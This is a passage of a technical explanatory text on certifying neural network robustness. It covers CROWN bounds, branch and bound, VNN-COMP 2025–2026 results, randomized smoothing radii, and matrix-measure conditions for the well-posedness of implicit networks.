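When both neurons in f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x + 2) are active over the whole input range, CROWN's linear bounds on them are exact. Substituting these bounds gives (x + 1) − (x + 2), so the x terms cancel and the bound is exactly −1. Interval propagation takes the worst case at every neuron, whereas CROWN adds up all the coefficients of x before taking the worst case.

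This takes more computation. The lines for a neuron depend on l and h, so the verifier has to run a backward substitution for every hidden layer before it can bound the margin. Zhang and colleagues still bounded networks with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. Reluplex, an exact solver of the time, could take several hours to find the minimum adversarial change for a network of 300 neurons.

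### The limit of treating neurons separately

Undecided neurons bring back part of the loss. Let p = ReLU(x + 0.5) and q = ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1, and let the margin be 0.1 + p − q. ReLU is increasing, so p is never below q and the margin is never below 0.1. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, build convolutional test networks from many such pairs. Every input is robust by construction, so they know the correct answer before they run a verifier.

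Interval propagation gives 0 as the lower limit of p and 1 as the upper limit of q, so its bound on the margin is 0.1 + 0 − 1 = −0.9. For CROWN, the input of p ranges from −0.5 to 1.5, so the area rule selects the lower line x + 0.5. The upper line for q is (x + 1)/2. The margin is then at least

0.1 + (x + 0.5) − (x + 1)/2 = 0.1 + x/2,

which falls to −0.4 at x = −1. This is better than −0.9 but still not a certificate.

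The lower line is sound for any slope α between 0 and 1. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the verifier α,β-CROWN chooses the slopes. Its α-CROWN component adjusts them by gradient ascent to raise the final lower bound, and it improves the ranges of the hidden neurons at the same time. In the example, the best slope is α = 0.5, because the terms in x then cancel and the bound is −0.15 everywhere.

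Adjusting the lines further cannot help. At x = −0.5, the values p = 0 and q = 0.25 satisfy every constraint that the two lower lines and the upper line impose on each neuron, and they give a margin of −0.15. The network cannot produce these values, because its actual value of q at x = −0.5 is 0. But each neuron's constraints already describe the smallest convex region that contains its ReLU graph. Any convex relaxation that considers one neuron at a time, including CROWN and a linear program over the same constraints, must therefore allow this point, however much computation it uses.

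Adding the constraint p ≥ q, which links the two neurons, removes the point and gives the exact minimum of 0.1. α,β-CROWN can add similar constraints, known as cutting planes. For small networks, it can also encode each neuron's on–off state exactly in a mixed-integer program. Dividing the problem into cases is a more widely applicable remedy.

### Branch and bound

An undecided ReLU can be represented exactly once the sign of its input is known. Branch and bound therefore picks an undecided neuron and creates two subproblems, one where its input is at most zero and one where it is at least zero. If the lower bound on the margin in a subproblem is positive, that subproblem is finished. Otherwise the verifier splits on another neuron. The search ends when no subproblem remains, which proves the claim, or when it finds an actual input with a margin of zero or less, which refutes it.

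In the example, one split on q is enough. For x ≥ 0 both neurons are on, and the margin is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. For x ≤ 0 the output of q is 0, and a lower line of slope 0 for p gives a bound of 0.1. The smaller value, 0.1, is the true minimum.

| Method | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.9 |
| Two lines, slope chosen by area | −0.4 |
| Two lines, optimised slope | −0.15 |
| Optimised slope and one split | 0.1 |

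Splitting q also halved the range of x. In a network with many inputs, the condition z ≤ 0 usually cuts the input box along a slanted surface, and bounding the margin over the whole box would ignore that cut. The β-CROWN component includes the condition through a multiplier β ≥ 0. Where z ≤ 0, adding βz to the margin m can only lower it, so any lower bound on m + βz over the whole box is also a lower bound on m in that subproblem. For the condition z ≥ 0, the method subtracts βz instead. It then adjusts β together with the slopes. Each subproblem can still be bounded by backward substitution, which a graphics processor can run for many subproblems at once.

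Splitting makes the method complete for ReLU networks. When every neuron in a subproblem has a fixed sign, the network is linear there, and a linear program can find the exact minimum margin. The search must end because there are finitely many sign patterns, but its speed in practice depends on discarding most of the search tree early. For tanh, splitting a neuron's range brings the two bounding lines closer together, but no finite number of splits makes them exact.

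Verifiers can also split the input box. This works well with five inputs, but halving each of the 3,072 inputs of a small colour image would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

Recent improvements aim to shrink the search tree. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the α,β-CROWN team describes Clip-and-Verify, which cuts away parts of a subproblem that the bounds have already settled and tightens the ranges of hidden neurons. The team says Clip-and-Verify more than halved problem size and running time when verifying the stability of neural network controllers.

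### What current verifiers can solve

The annual VNN-COMP competition gives each verifier a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer, either a proof or a valid counterexample, earns 10 points, and a wrong one loses 150. The organisers scale the results so that each benchmark counts equally. In 2025, α,β-CROWN came first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third, on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks.

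The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks containing 3,373 instances. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 instances, or 94%. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote over two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, solved 92%. PyRAT solved 79% and NeuralSAT 78%. The leading tools ran on a machine with one 24 GB graphics processor.

These percentages partly reflect the mix of problems. The safeNLP benchmark of small sentence classifiers supplies 1,080 of the instances, and both leaders solved all of them. Without it, α,β-CROWN's share is 91%. The percentages also include both proofs and counterexamples, of which α,β-CROWN found 1,982 and 1,182 respectively.

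SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, roughly indicates how much splitting adds. It searches for a counterexample, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner, but only 544 proofs. Part of the gap may come from networks it could not process in time. The table compares it with the two leaders on six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | SuperSimple |
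|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP, sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 62% | 56% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100, images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 80% | 79% | 17% |
| TinyImageNet, images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 89% | 89% | 18% |
| VGG-16, images | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min on average | 100% | 89% | 0% |

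Verification methods have improved considerably on ACAS Xu. When researchers first posed its properties, verifying them took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, PyRAT and the two leading tools each settled all 186 instances within the 116-second limit.

A network's parameter count is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of the 138-million-parameter VGG-16 network, some of which let only a single pixel change, but it solved 123 of 200 instances on vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters. Transformers multiply varying quantities together and apply softmax, and both operations are harder to enclose between lines than ReLU. For the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer benchmarks, the α,β-CROWN team also removed images that plain CROWN could certify easily, so the scores understate performance on an unfiltered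 test set.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, but this is weak evidence that it handles transformers better. The organisers counted the proofs as correct because no tool produced a counterexample, and the benchmark's designers had already excluded most images with known counterexamples. The designers warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT also lost points for ten incorrect results on other benchmarks. Eight of the 13 tools, including α,β-CROWN, had at least one result that the organisers classed as incorrect or lacking a counterexample.

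Difficulty also depends on how many neurons remain undecided. The Relusplitter benchmark takes existing problems and rewrites some of the networks so that they compute the same function with more undecided neurons. Both leaders solved all 120 instances, while PyRAT solved 78%.

Networks trained to be certifiable can still take a long time to verify completely. To build a benchmark of such networks, Kaulen first ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties of six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. It left 5% undecided overall, and 14% for one wide network. The benchmark samples heavily from the slow and undecided cases, and α,β-CROWN solved 38 of its 60 instances.

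To certify a feedforward network at one input, it makes sense to try intervals first, then linear bounds with optimised slopes, and to split neurons only if both fail. Training the network with interval bounds can make intervals sufficient more often. An implicit network needs a further step because its state depends on itself, so there is no first layer where propagation can start.

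## Certifying predictions averaged over random noise

Randomized smoothing certifies a classifier from its outputs alone. It adds random noise to an input many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy, and takes the most common answer. The classifier doesn't need to be contractive or monotone, or to have a finite Lipschitz constant. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes smoothing as applicable to any classifier without modification, because the certificate depends only on how often the classifier returns each class. This includes any implicit network whose solver returns a class for every input.

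### The vote replaces the network

Let f be the original classifier, and let η be a vector of independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ in every component. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to return on a noisy copy:

g(u) = the class c with the largest probability P(f(u + η) = c).

The certificate applies to g and gives no guarantee for f. Suppose f has a single input and returns class A everywhere except between 0.10 and 0.11, where it returns B. At u = 0 with σ = 0.25, f still returns A for about 98.5% of the noisy copies, so the certified radius for g is about 0.55, but f itself changes its answer at a distance of 0.10. Predictions must therefore come from g for the certificate to cover them, which means running f many times per input.

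The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values, so noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical ℓ2 length of 0.25·√3072, about 14, while the certified radius is usually below 1. Ordinary classifiers do badly on such noisy images, so Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter trained f on images with noise of the same σ (*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, 2019).

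### Where the radius comes from

Suppose f returns class A on noisy copies of u with probability at least p, where p > 1/2. To certify an altered input v at distance r from u, we must show that f still returns A on noisy copies of v with probability above 1/2. The proof uses no other information about f, so it must hold for every classifier that meets the bound at u, including the one least likely to return A on noisy copies of v.

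Let s measure position along the line from u to v, with s = 0 at u and s = r at v. At any point, the density of the noise around v divided by the density of the noise around u is

exp((rs − r²/2)/σ²).

This ratio grows with s and does not depend on the other directions. The worst classifier assigns A to the points where the ratio is smallest, because they add the least probability at v for a given probability p at u. These points form the half-space s ≤ σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t, not the activation function of an implicit network.

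Moving from u to v brings the centre of the noise closer to the boundary by r, and the share of A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). This exceeds 1/2 exactly when r is less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is 0.32. For a 32×32 colour image, dividing R by √3072 gives an ℓ∞ radius of about 0.0058, or 1.5 grey levels out of 255.

A proof that uses only p cannot certify a radius larger than R, because f could be the half-space classifier. Cohen and colleagues also show that for a linear classifier, smoothing does not change any predictions and R is the exact distance to the decision boundary. For a neural network, the smoothed classifier may be robust well beyond R.

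The same radius follows from a Lipschitz bound. Cohen and colleagues cite a later result that Φ⁻¹ of a class's vote share has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, however steep f is. For class A, this quantity is at least Φ⁻¹(p) at u, so it stays positive and A keeps its majority at any distance less than σΦ⁻¹(p) from u. Averaging over noise provides the sensitivity bound that LipSDP has to compute from the weights.

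If the runner-up's probability is at most q, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). This formula can certify an input even when no class has a majority. With σ = 0.25, p = 0.45 and q = 0.1, the radius is 0.14. The standard procedure uses the simpler bound q = 1 − p and certifies nothing in this case.

### Sampling, confidence and abstention

Nobody can compute the vote shares of a large network exactly, so the procedure estimates them. It first draws a small sample, typically 100 noisy copies of the input, and picks the most common class. It then draws a fresh, much larger sample and counts the votes for that class. Using the same votes for both steps would tend to overstate the chosen class's share.

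The count gives the Clopper–Pearson lower confidence bound p, which is the true share at which a count at least this high would occur with probability α. If p exceeds 1/2, the procedure returns the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p), and otherwise it abstains. The table uses σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001. The middle columns assume that 90% of the votes go to the leading class, and the last column gives the radius if all of them do.

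| Noisy copies | Lower bound p at 90% | Radius at 90% | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.775 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| 10,000 | 0.890 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.897 | 0.32 | 0.95 |

Even a unanimous vote leaves some uncertainty about the true share, so the number of samples limits the certified radius. Taking ten times as many samples raises this limit only from 0.80 to 0.95, and larger radii generally require more noise.

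α is the probability that random sampling produces a false certificate for an input. Certifying 10,000 images at α = 0.001 could therefore produce up to ten false certificates on average. The probability has nothing to do with the attacker's luck, because if the bound on the vote share is valid, the certificate covers every change within the radius. A smaller α costs little. With 100,000 samples and 90% of the votes, reducing α to one in a million lowers the radius only from 0.316 to 0.314.

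Prediction also relies on sampling, and the usual procedure takes a vote among the samples and abstains unless the winner's lead is statistically clear. When Cohen and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 abstained on 12% of images with 100 samples, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can raise these rates by moving an input to a point just inside the certified radius where the vote is nearly tied. The ideal vote g still returns the right class there, but a finite sample may not show a clear winner.

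Certification takes far longer than prediction. On one graphics processor, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet photograph with 100,000 samples, compared with 0.15 seconds for a prediction with 100. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images this way takes over 1,500 GPU-hours, and explores sharing the work across inputs. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) passes the noise through a locally linearised model of the network and reports certification nearly ten times as fast. Because linearisation is an approximation, the resulting radius is a certificate only if the calculation also accounts for the error.

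### The limit on ℓ∞ radii

Gaussian noise has the same distribution in every direction, which suits the round ℓ2 ball. Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions might suit other norms. Laplace noise does work for the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. Blum, Dick and colleagues proved in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020) that any noise suitable for the ℓ∞ box must grow with d, the number of input values.

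Suppose a noise distribution guarantees radius ε for every possible base classifier, at every input where the vote shares of the top two classes differ by more than δ. Then the noise around u must overlap heavily with the noise around v, for every v in the box of radius ε around u. Otherwise, some classifier could tell the two apart so reliably that its majority vote could change between u and v, which would break the guarantee.

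The corners of the box make this difficult. There are at least d/2 mutually perpendicular shifts that stay inside the box and have ℓ2 length at least ε√(d/2). To hide each of these shifts, the noise has to be spread widely in each of these directions. Adding up the spread over all of them shows that the average noise variance per input value is at least

ε²d(1 − δ)/(800δ²).

The standard deviation therefore has to grow in proportion to √d. Blum and colleagues show that this growth rate applies to 99% of the input values. They also prove that for every ℓp norm with p > 2, the required variance grows as d^(1−2/p).

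With pixel values from 0 to 1, ε = 8/255 (a common test radius) and δ = 0.5, the formula requires an average noise level of at least 0.61 for a 224×224 colour image and 0.09 for a 32×32 image. Gaussian smoothing requires far more noise, with σ about 18 for the larger image and 2.6 for the smaller.

The formula thus gives a value about 30 times smaller than the one required for Gaussian noise at either size, but both grow with d at the same rate. Because of this matching growth rate, Blum and colleagues call it almost optimal to certify an ℓ2 radius with Gaussian noise and divide it by √d. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for noise drawn independently for each input value.

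The theorem applies only to guarantees that hold for every base classifier, so a proof that uses the weights or structure of a particular network is not subject to it. It does not rule out classifiers that are robust in ℓ∞, and it permits certification at small radii. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 colour images in ten classes, Blum and colleagues certified 62.6% of test images at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. The best deterministic method in their comparison reached 54.0%.

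A larger d does not always make the noise more harmful. Blum and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32×32 to 48×48 and 64×64 and raised σ in proportion to √d, from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24. Certified accuracy at each ℓ∞ radius stayed similar. Doubling the width and height turns each pixel into about four nearly equal ones, and averaging these halves the noise, which offsets the doubling of σ. This would not work if the extra pixels carried fine detail. Blum and colleagues suggest reducing the input's dimension before smoothing but did not test this.

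### Denoisers and current results

Training a large classifier on noisy images takes a lot of compute, and many good classifiers already exist. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) instead places a denoiser, a network that removes noise, in front of a pretrained classifier. The radius formula still applies because the denoiser and classifier together count as f. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used a pretrained diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, as the denoiser. Without retraining either part, they certified 71% of ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, 14 percentage points above the previous best.

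The denoiser's errors grow with σ. If it estimates the noise as η̂ instead of η, it returns the original image plus η − η̂, which may not resemble anything in the classifier's training data. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) adjust the sampled noise to make the denoised image harder to classify, then train the classifier on that image. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 62.8% at radius 0.5 and 46.6% at 1.0. On ImageNet, it was 74% at 0.5, 64% at 1.0 and 29% at 3.0.

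These are among the highest figures published in 2025, but they come from small test samples of 500 CIFAR-10 images and 100 ImageNet images. The ImageNet figures have a standard error of four to five percentage points. A 2019 method that trains f against attacks on the smoothed classifier had already reached 63.4% at radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, so the denoiser helps mainly at larger radii. Even an ℓ2 radius of 3.0 on a 224×224 colour image guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only two grey levels.

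Certifying a large radius requires a large σ, but a small σ works better for small radii because it blurs less detail. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, choose σ separately for each image. The usual proof fails if σ changes between u and v, so they use a second smoothed classifier to choose σ and certify that the choice is constant throughout a ball around u. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the two failure probabilities add up to at most 0.001.

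| Method | Samples | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 0.75 | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.0 | ImageNet, 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 100,000 | 43% | 32% | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 10,000 | 62.8% | 54.6% | 74% | 64% | 40% |
| Sun and colleagues, best fixed σ | 10,000 | 57.0% | 38.2% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 24.0% |
| Sun and colleagues, σ per image | 10,000 | 45.3% | 34.2% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% |

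The rows use different classifiers and test images, so small differences between papers mean little. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, the best fixed σ did better than choosing σ per image at every radius in the table, even though the fixed version used a classifier without further training. The adaptive method's advantage is that one system covers the whole range of radii. With σ fixed at 0.25, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is zero at radius 1.0, because 10,000 samples cannot certify a radius above 0.80. The adaptive system certifies 17.8% of images at radius 1.25 and 6.7% at 2.0. The 8.6% and 17.1% gains that Sun and colleagues report on ImageNet are relative to an earlier adaptive method and amount to 4.8 and 7.0 percentage points.

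Choosing σ per image raised the average certification time on CIFAR-10 from 14 to 23 seconds with 10,000 samples. Cohen and colleagues needed only 15 seconds for 100,000 samples, even on an older graphics processor, because their classifier was smaller and ran without a denoiser.

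## Checking that an implicit network has one stable output

A deterministic certificate, unlike randomized smoothing, is a statement about the solution x of x = Φ(Ax + Bu + b), so its proof must first show that exactly one solution exists for every input.

The earlier one-neuron example, x = ReLU(ax + u), had two solutions, 0 and 1, when a = 2 and u = −1. Suppose the scores are y₁ = x and y₂ = 0.5. A solver that starts at either solution stays there, so it returns class 2 if it starts at 0 and class 1 if it starts at 1. A bound on how far one solution moves does not guarantee anything about a solver that reaches the other. When a = 1, the equation has no solution for any positive u, and every x ≥ 0 is a solution for u = 0.

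El Ghaoui and colleagues illustrate that for negative a, the neuron has exactly one solution for every u. With a = −3 and u = 1, the solution is x = 1/4. But repeated substitution starting from 0 alternates between 0 and 1 forever, so this method can fail even when a network is well-posed. Averaging the old and new values fixes this. If each step keeps three quarters of the old x and adds one quarter of ReLU(1 − 3x), the first step from 0 reaches 1/4 and later steps stay there.

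Ordinary training does not prevent these problems. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (2026) notes that the repeated layer of a deep equilibrium model is generally not a contraction, so solvers are not guaranteed to converge and need an unpredictable amount of computation. According to *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, typical initial weights often satisfy that paper's condition for a unique solution, but after training they normally no longer do.

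### The matrix measure

A norm treats weights of −3 and 3 alike, because both triple the size of a difference. In the neuron above they have opposite effects, since a negative weight pushes back against any change in x. The matrix measure keeps this distinction:

μ(A) = lim (‖I + hA‖ − 1)/h as h falls to 0.

For a single weight a, |1 + ha| equals 1 + ha when h is small, so μ is a, including its sign. Dahlquist and Lozinskii discovered this quantity independently in 1958. Davydov, Jafarpour and colleagues (2023) use its other name, the logarithmic norm, in *Non-Euclidean Monotone Operator Theory and Applications*. If a state follows the linear equation dx/dt = Ax, the distance between two trajectories grows no faster than e^(μ(A)t), so it shrinks if μ(A) is negative.

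Each norm has its own measure. In ℓ2, a vector v of length 1 becomes v + hAv, whose length is 1 + h(v·Av) plus terms of order h². The largest possible value of v·Av is the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of A, so

μ₂(A) = λmax((A + Aᵀ)/2).

In ℓ∞, the absolute values in row i of I + hA add up to 1 + h(aᵢᵢ + Σ|aᵢⱼ|) for small h, where the sum runs over j ≠ i. Therefore

μ∞(A) = max over i of (aᵢᵢ + Σ|aᵢⱼ|).

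This is the row-sum norm, except that the diagonal entries keep their signs. The weighted version gives each neuron a positive weight ηᵢ and measures a state by the largest |xᵢ|/ηᵢ, which amounts to using a separate unit for each neuron. Each off-diagonal term |aᵢⱼ| in the row sums then becomes |aᵢⱼ|ηⱼ/ηᵢ.

A matrix measure never exceeds the corresponding norm and can be far below it. For a 2×2 matrix A with a on the diagonal and b off it, ‖A‖∞ < 1 requires |a| + |b| < 1, but μ∞(A) < 1 requires only a + |b| < 1, which puts no lower bound on a.

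The one-sided Lipschitz constant extends the same idea to nonlinear maps. It is the smallest upper bound, over all points, on the matrix measure of the map's Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives. Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Implicit Networks via Non-Euclidean Contractions*, give the example f(x) = −x − x³. Its slope, −1 − 3x², has no lower bound, so f has no Lipschitz constant, but its one-sided constant is −1.

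The Jacobian of Φ(Ax + Bu + b) with respect to x is DA, where D is a diagonal matrix of activation slopes. μ∞(A) is the largest row sum of A, where each sum adds the diagonal entry to the absolute values of the other entries. If every slope is between 0 and 1, D multiplies each row sum by a number in that range, so the one-sided Lipschitz constant in ℓ∞ is at most max(μ∞(A), 0).

### What the activation function must satisfy

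The conditions below assume that the activation function acts on each neuron separately, never decreases and never has a slope above 1. For any two inputs p and p′ to a neuron,

φ(p) − φ(p′) = d(p − p′) for some d between 0 and 1.

ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid all qualify. ReLU has no derivative at zero, but the proofs need only this ratio.

Requiring φ to be nondecreasing ensures that a negative self-connection opposes change. With the decreasing function φ(z) = ReLU(−z) and a self-connection of −2, the equation becomes x = ReLU(2x − u). This equation has two solutions for u = 1 and none for u = −1, even though μ(A) = −2.

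Limiting the activation's slope to 1 stops it from amplifying the weights. With φ(z) = 2·ReLU(z) and a weight of 0.6, the effective weight is 1.2, and the equation has no solution for u = 1. For an increasing activation with a maximum slope of β, one can test βA instead of A, because substituting x = βw gives an equation for w whose activation has a maximum slope of 1. The sigmoid's maximum slope is 1/4, so a sigmoid network may have weights four times as large. GELU's slope ranges from about −0.13 to 1.13, so it fails both the requirement to be increasing and the slope limit.

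The weights ηᵢ are valid because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. Changing a neuron's unit of measurement stretches the graph of its activation function equally in both directions, so its slopes don't change. This argument fails for softmax because each of its outputs depends on several neurons. El Ghaoui and colleagues handle such functions by grouping the neurons into blocks, replacing each block of A with its norm, and multiplying by the Lipschitz constant of the block's activation.

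### Which condition implies which

With ReLU, the equation has exactly one solution for every input offset if and only if every principal minor of I − A is positive. A principal minor is the determinant of the submatrix left after deleting some or no rows and the matching columns. A network with 100 hidden neurons has 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 principal minors, so practical methods use conditions that are sufficient but not necessary.

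El Ghaoui and colleagues give two such conditions. The simpler, ‖A‖∞ < 1, makes each substitution a contraction in ℓ∞. The other requires the Perron–Frobenius eigenvalue of |A|, the matrix of absolute values, to be below 1. This eigenvalue, which every nonnegative matrix has, is real and at least as large as the magnitude of any other. Adjusting the weights ηᵢ can bring the weighted ‖A‖∞ arbitrarily close to this eigenvalue but never below it, so the second condition is weaker than the first. Plain repeated substitution converges under either condition. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) applies the Perron–Frobenius test to networks that control a physical system.

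*Monotone operator equilibrium networks* requires I − A to be strongly monotone, meaning that v·(I − A)v ≥ m‖v‖² for some m > 0 and every v. This is equivalent to μ₂(A) ≤ 1 − m, because μ₂(A) is the largest value of v·Av over unit vectors v. *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (2026) calls m a margin. Adding an error matrix E to A raises μ₂ by at most ‖E‖₂, so I − (A + E) is still strongly monotone if ‖E‖₂ < m.

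Jafarpour and colleagues require the weighted μ∞(A) to be below 1 for some choice of norm weights. If the norm weights are equal, the absolute values of the network weights entering each neuron i from other neurons must add up to less than 1 − aᵢᵢ, so a neuron with a negative self-weight aᵢᵢ can have larger weights from other neurons.

The first matrix in the table is

A = [ −1/4 , −1/4 ; 3/4 , −1/4 ],

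with a semicolon between the rows. A matrix passes a test if the value is below 1.

| Matrix A | ‖A‖∞ | Perron–Frobenius eigenvalue of the absolute values | Lowest weighted μ∞ | μ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [ −1/4 , −1/4 ; 3/4 , −1/4 ] | 1 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0 |
| [ −3 ] | 3 | 3 | −3 | −3 |
| [ 0 , 0 ; 4 , 0 ] | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| [ 0 , −2 ; 2 , 0 ] | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The first matrix in the table narrowly fails the norm test and passes the others. With equal weights, its μ∞ is −1/4 + 3/4 = 1/2, attained in the second row. The second matrix, a self-damping neuron, passes only the tests based on matrix measures. The third is a feedforward network in which one neuron feeds another with weight 4. It has no feedback, so it is always well-posed, but it fails the μ₂ test. In the fourth, one neuron excites another, which inhibits the first, and only the μ₂ test shows that this loop is harmless.

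If ‖A‖∞ < 1, the Perron–Frobenius condition holds. That condition in turn implies that some weighted μ∞ is below 1, because a matrix measure never exceeds the norm with the same weights. Neither converse is true. The weighted μ∞ and unweighted μ₂ conditions do not imply each other, as the last two matrices show.

A 2022 review by Jafarpour and colleagues describes the μ∞ condition as less conservative than the Perron–Frobenius one. That is true if the weights can be chosen freely, but with equal weights μ∞ is 4 for the feedforward pair, so the pair fails the μ∞ test while passing the Perron–Frobenius test. Finding good weights takes one eigenvalue computation. Replacing the off-diagonal entries of A with their absolute values gives a matrix whose largest real eigenvalue is the lowest weighted μ∞. If the matching eigenvector has only positive entries, it supplies the weights. For the first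 matrix, the best weights are 1 and √3.

*Lipschitz Bounded Equilibrium Networks* (2020) extends the ℓ2 condition by measuring states with a weighted inner product, so that more networks satisfy it. Havens, Araujo and colleagues show that the resulting family includes the unweighted monotone equilibrium networks and several feedforward designs with built-in Lipschitz bounds.

If each neuron has its own weight, every matrix that passes the weighted μ∞ test also satisfies the weighted ℓ2 condition. The matrix with absolute values off the diagonal has the same eigenvalues as its transpose, so if its rows pass for one set of weights, its columns pass for another. Combining the two sets gives weights for which the symmetric part also passes. But searching for ℓ2 weights directly requires a semidefinite program, and an ℓ2 test does not directly give an ℓ∞ bound.

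El Ghaoui and colleagues prove that feeding the output of one implicit network into another gives a well-posed network exactly when both parts are well-posed. This does not hold when the networks feed into each other. For example, the neurons x₁ = ReLU(2x₂ + u) and x₂ = ReLU(x₁) are each well-posed when the other's value is fixed, but together they give x₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + u), which can have two solutions or none.

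### Averaging makes the iteration contract

Under the μ∞ condition, the solution can be computed with the averaged iteration

x ← (1 − α)x + αΦ(Ax + Bu + b),

where α lies between 0 and 1. For any positive α, a state that this step leaves unchanged satisfies x = Φ(Ax + Bu + b), so averaging does not alter the solutions.

To see why the iteration contracts, take two states that differ by δ, and let δᵢ⁺ be the difference in component i after one step. The slope ratio dᵢ of the activation gives

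δᵢ⁺ = (1 − α + αdᵢaᵢᵢ)δᵢ + αdᵢ·Σ aᵢⱼδⱼ,

where the sum again runs over j ≠ i. The coefficient of δᵢ is at least 1 − α + α·min(aᵢᵢ, 0). It is never negative as long as α is at most

α* = 1/(1 − minᵢ min(aᵢᵢ, 0)).

Taking absolute values then leaves the sign of aᵢᵢ intact, and

|δᵢ⁺| ≤ (1 − α + αdᵢ(aᵢᵢ + Σ|aᵢⱼ|))·‖δ‖∞ ≤ (1 − α(1 − max(μ∞(A), 0)))·‖δ‖∞.

The last factor is below 1 whenever μ∞(A) < 1, so each step is a contraction. The iteration therefore converges to the same state from any starting point, so a solution exists and is unique. The factor is smallest at α = α*. With unequal weights, the same proof applies after dividing each component by its weight.

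Without averaging, α is 1 and the coefficient of δᵢ can be as low as aᵢᵢ. A strongly negative self-connection then makes the iteration overshoot, which is why the neuron with weight −3 jumped between 0 and 1. For that neuron, α* = 1/4, the value used earlier.

For the two-neuron matrix, α* = 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8 and the contraction factor is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, so 14 steps reduce any initial error by a factor of 1,000. Using weights 1 and √3 leaves the iteration unchanged but lowers the guaranteed factor to 0.35 in the weighted norm, where seven steps are enough for the same reduction.

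As an example, let

B = [ 1/2 , 1 ; 1 , 1/2 ], b = 0, u = (1, 1),

with ReLU activations. Then Bu = (1.5, 1.5). Starting from zero, the first three steps give (1.2, 1.2), (0.96, 1.92) and (0.82, 1.78), close to the exact solution of (0.86, 1.71).

The averaged iteration comes from contraction theory, the study of systems whose trajectories all approach one another. Consider the differential equation

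dx/dt = −x + Φ(Ax + Bu + b).

The equilibria of the associated differential equation are exactly the solutions of the network's equation, and an Euler step of size α gives the averaged iteration. The one-sided Lipschitz constant of the differential equation's right-hand side is at most −1 + max(μ∞(A), 0). This bound is negative under the μ∞ condition, so any two trajectories converge to each other.

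Jafarpour and colleagues cite Lohmiller and Slotine's *On contraction analysis for non-linear systems* (1998) as one source of this criterion. They build on *Non-Euclidean contraction theory for robust nonlinear stability* (2021), in which Davydov, Jafarpour and Bullo developed the criterion for norms such as ℓ∞.

The right-hand side of a differential equation is strongly contracting in ℓ2 exactly when its negative is a strongly monotone operator. Davydov and colleagues extend monotone operator theory to ℓ∞ because a system may contract in another norm without contracting in ℓ2.

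### Solving the equation by operator splitting

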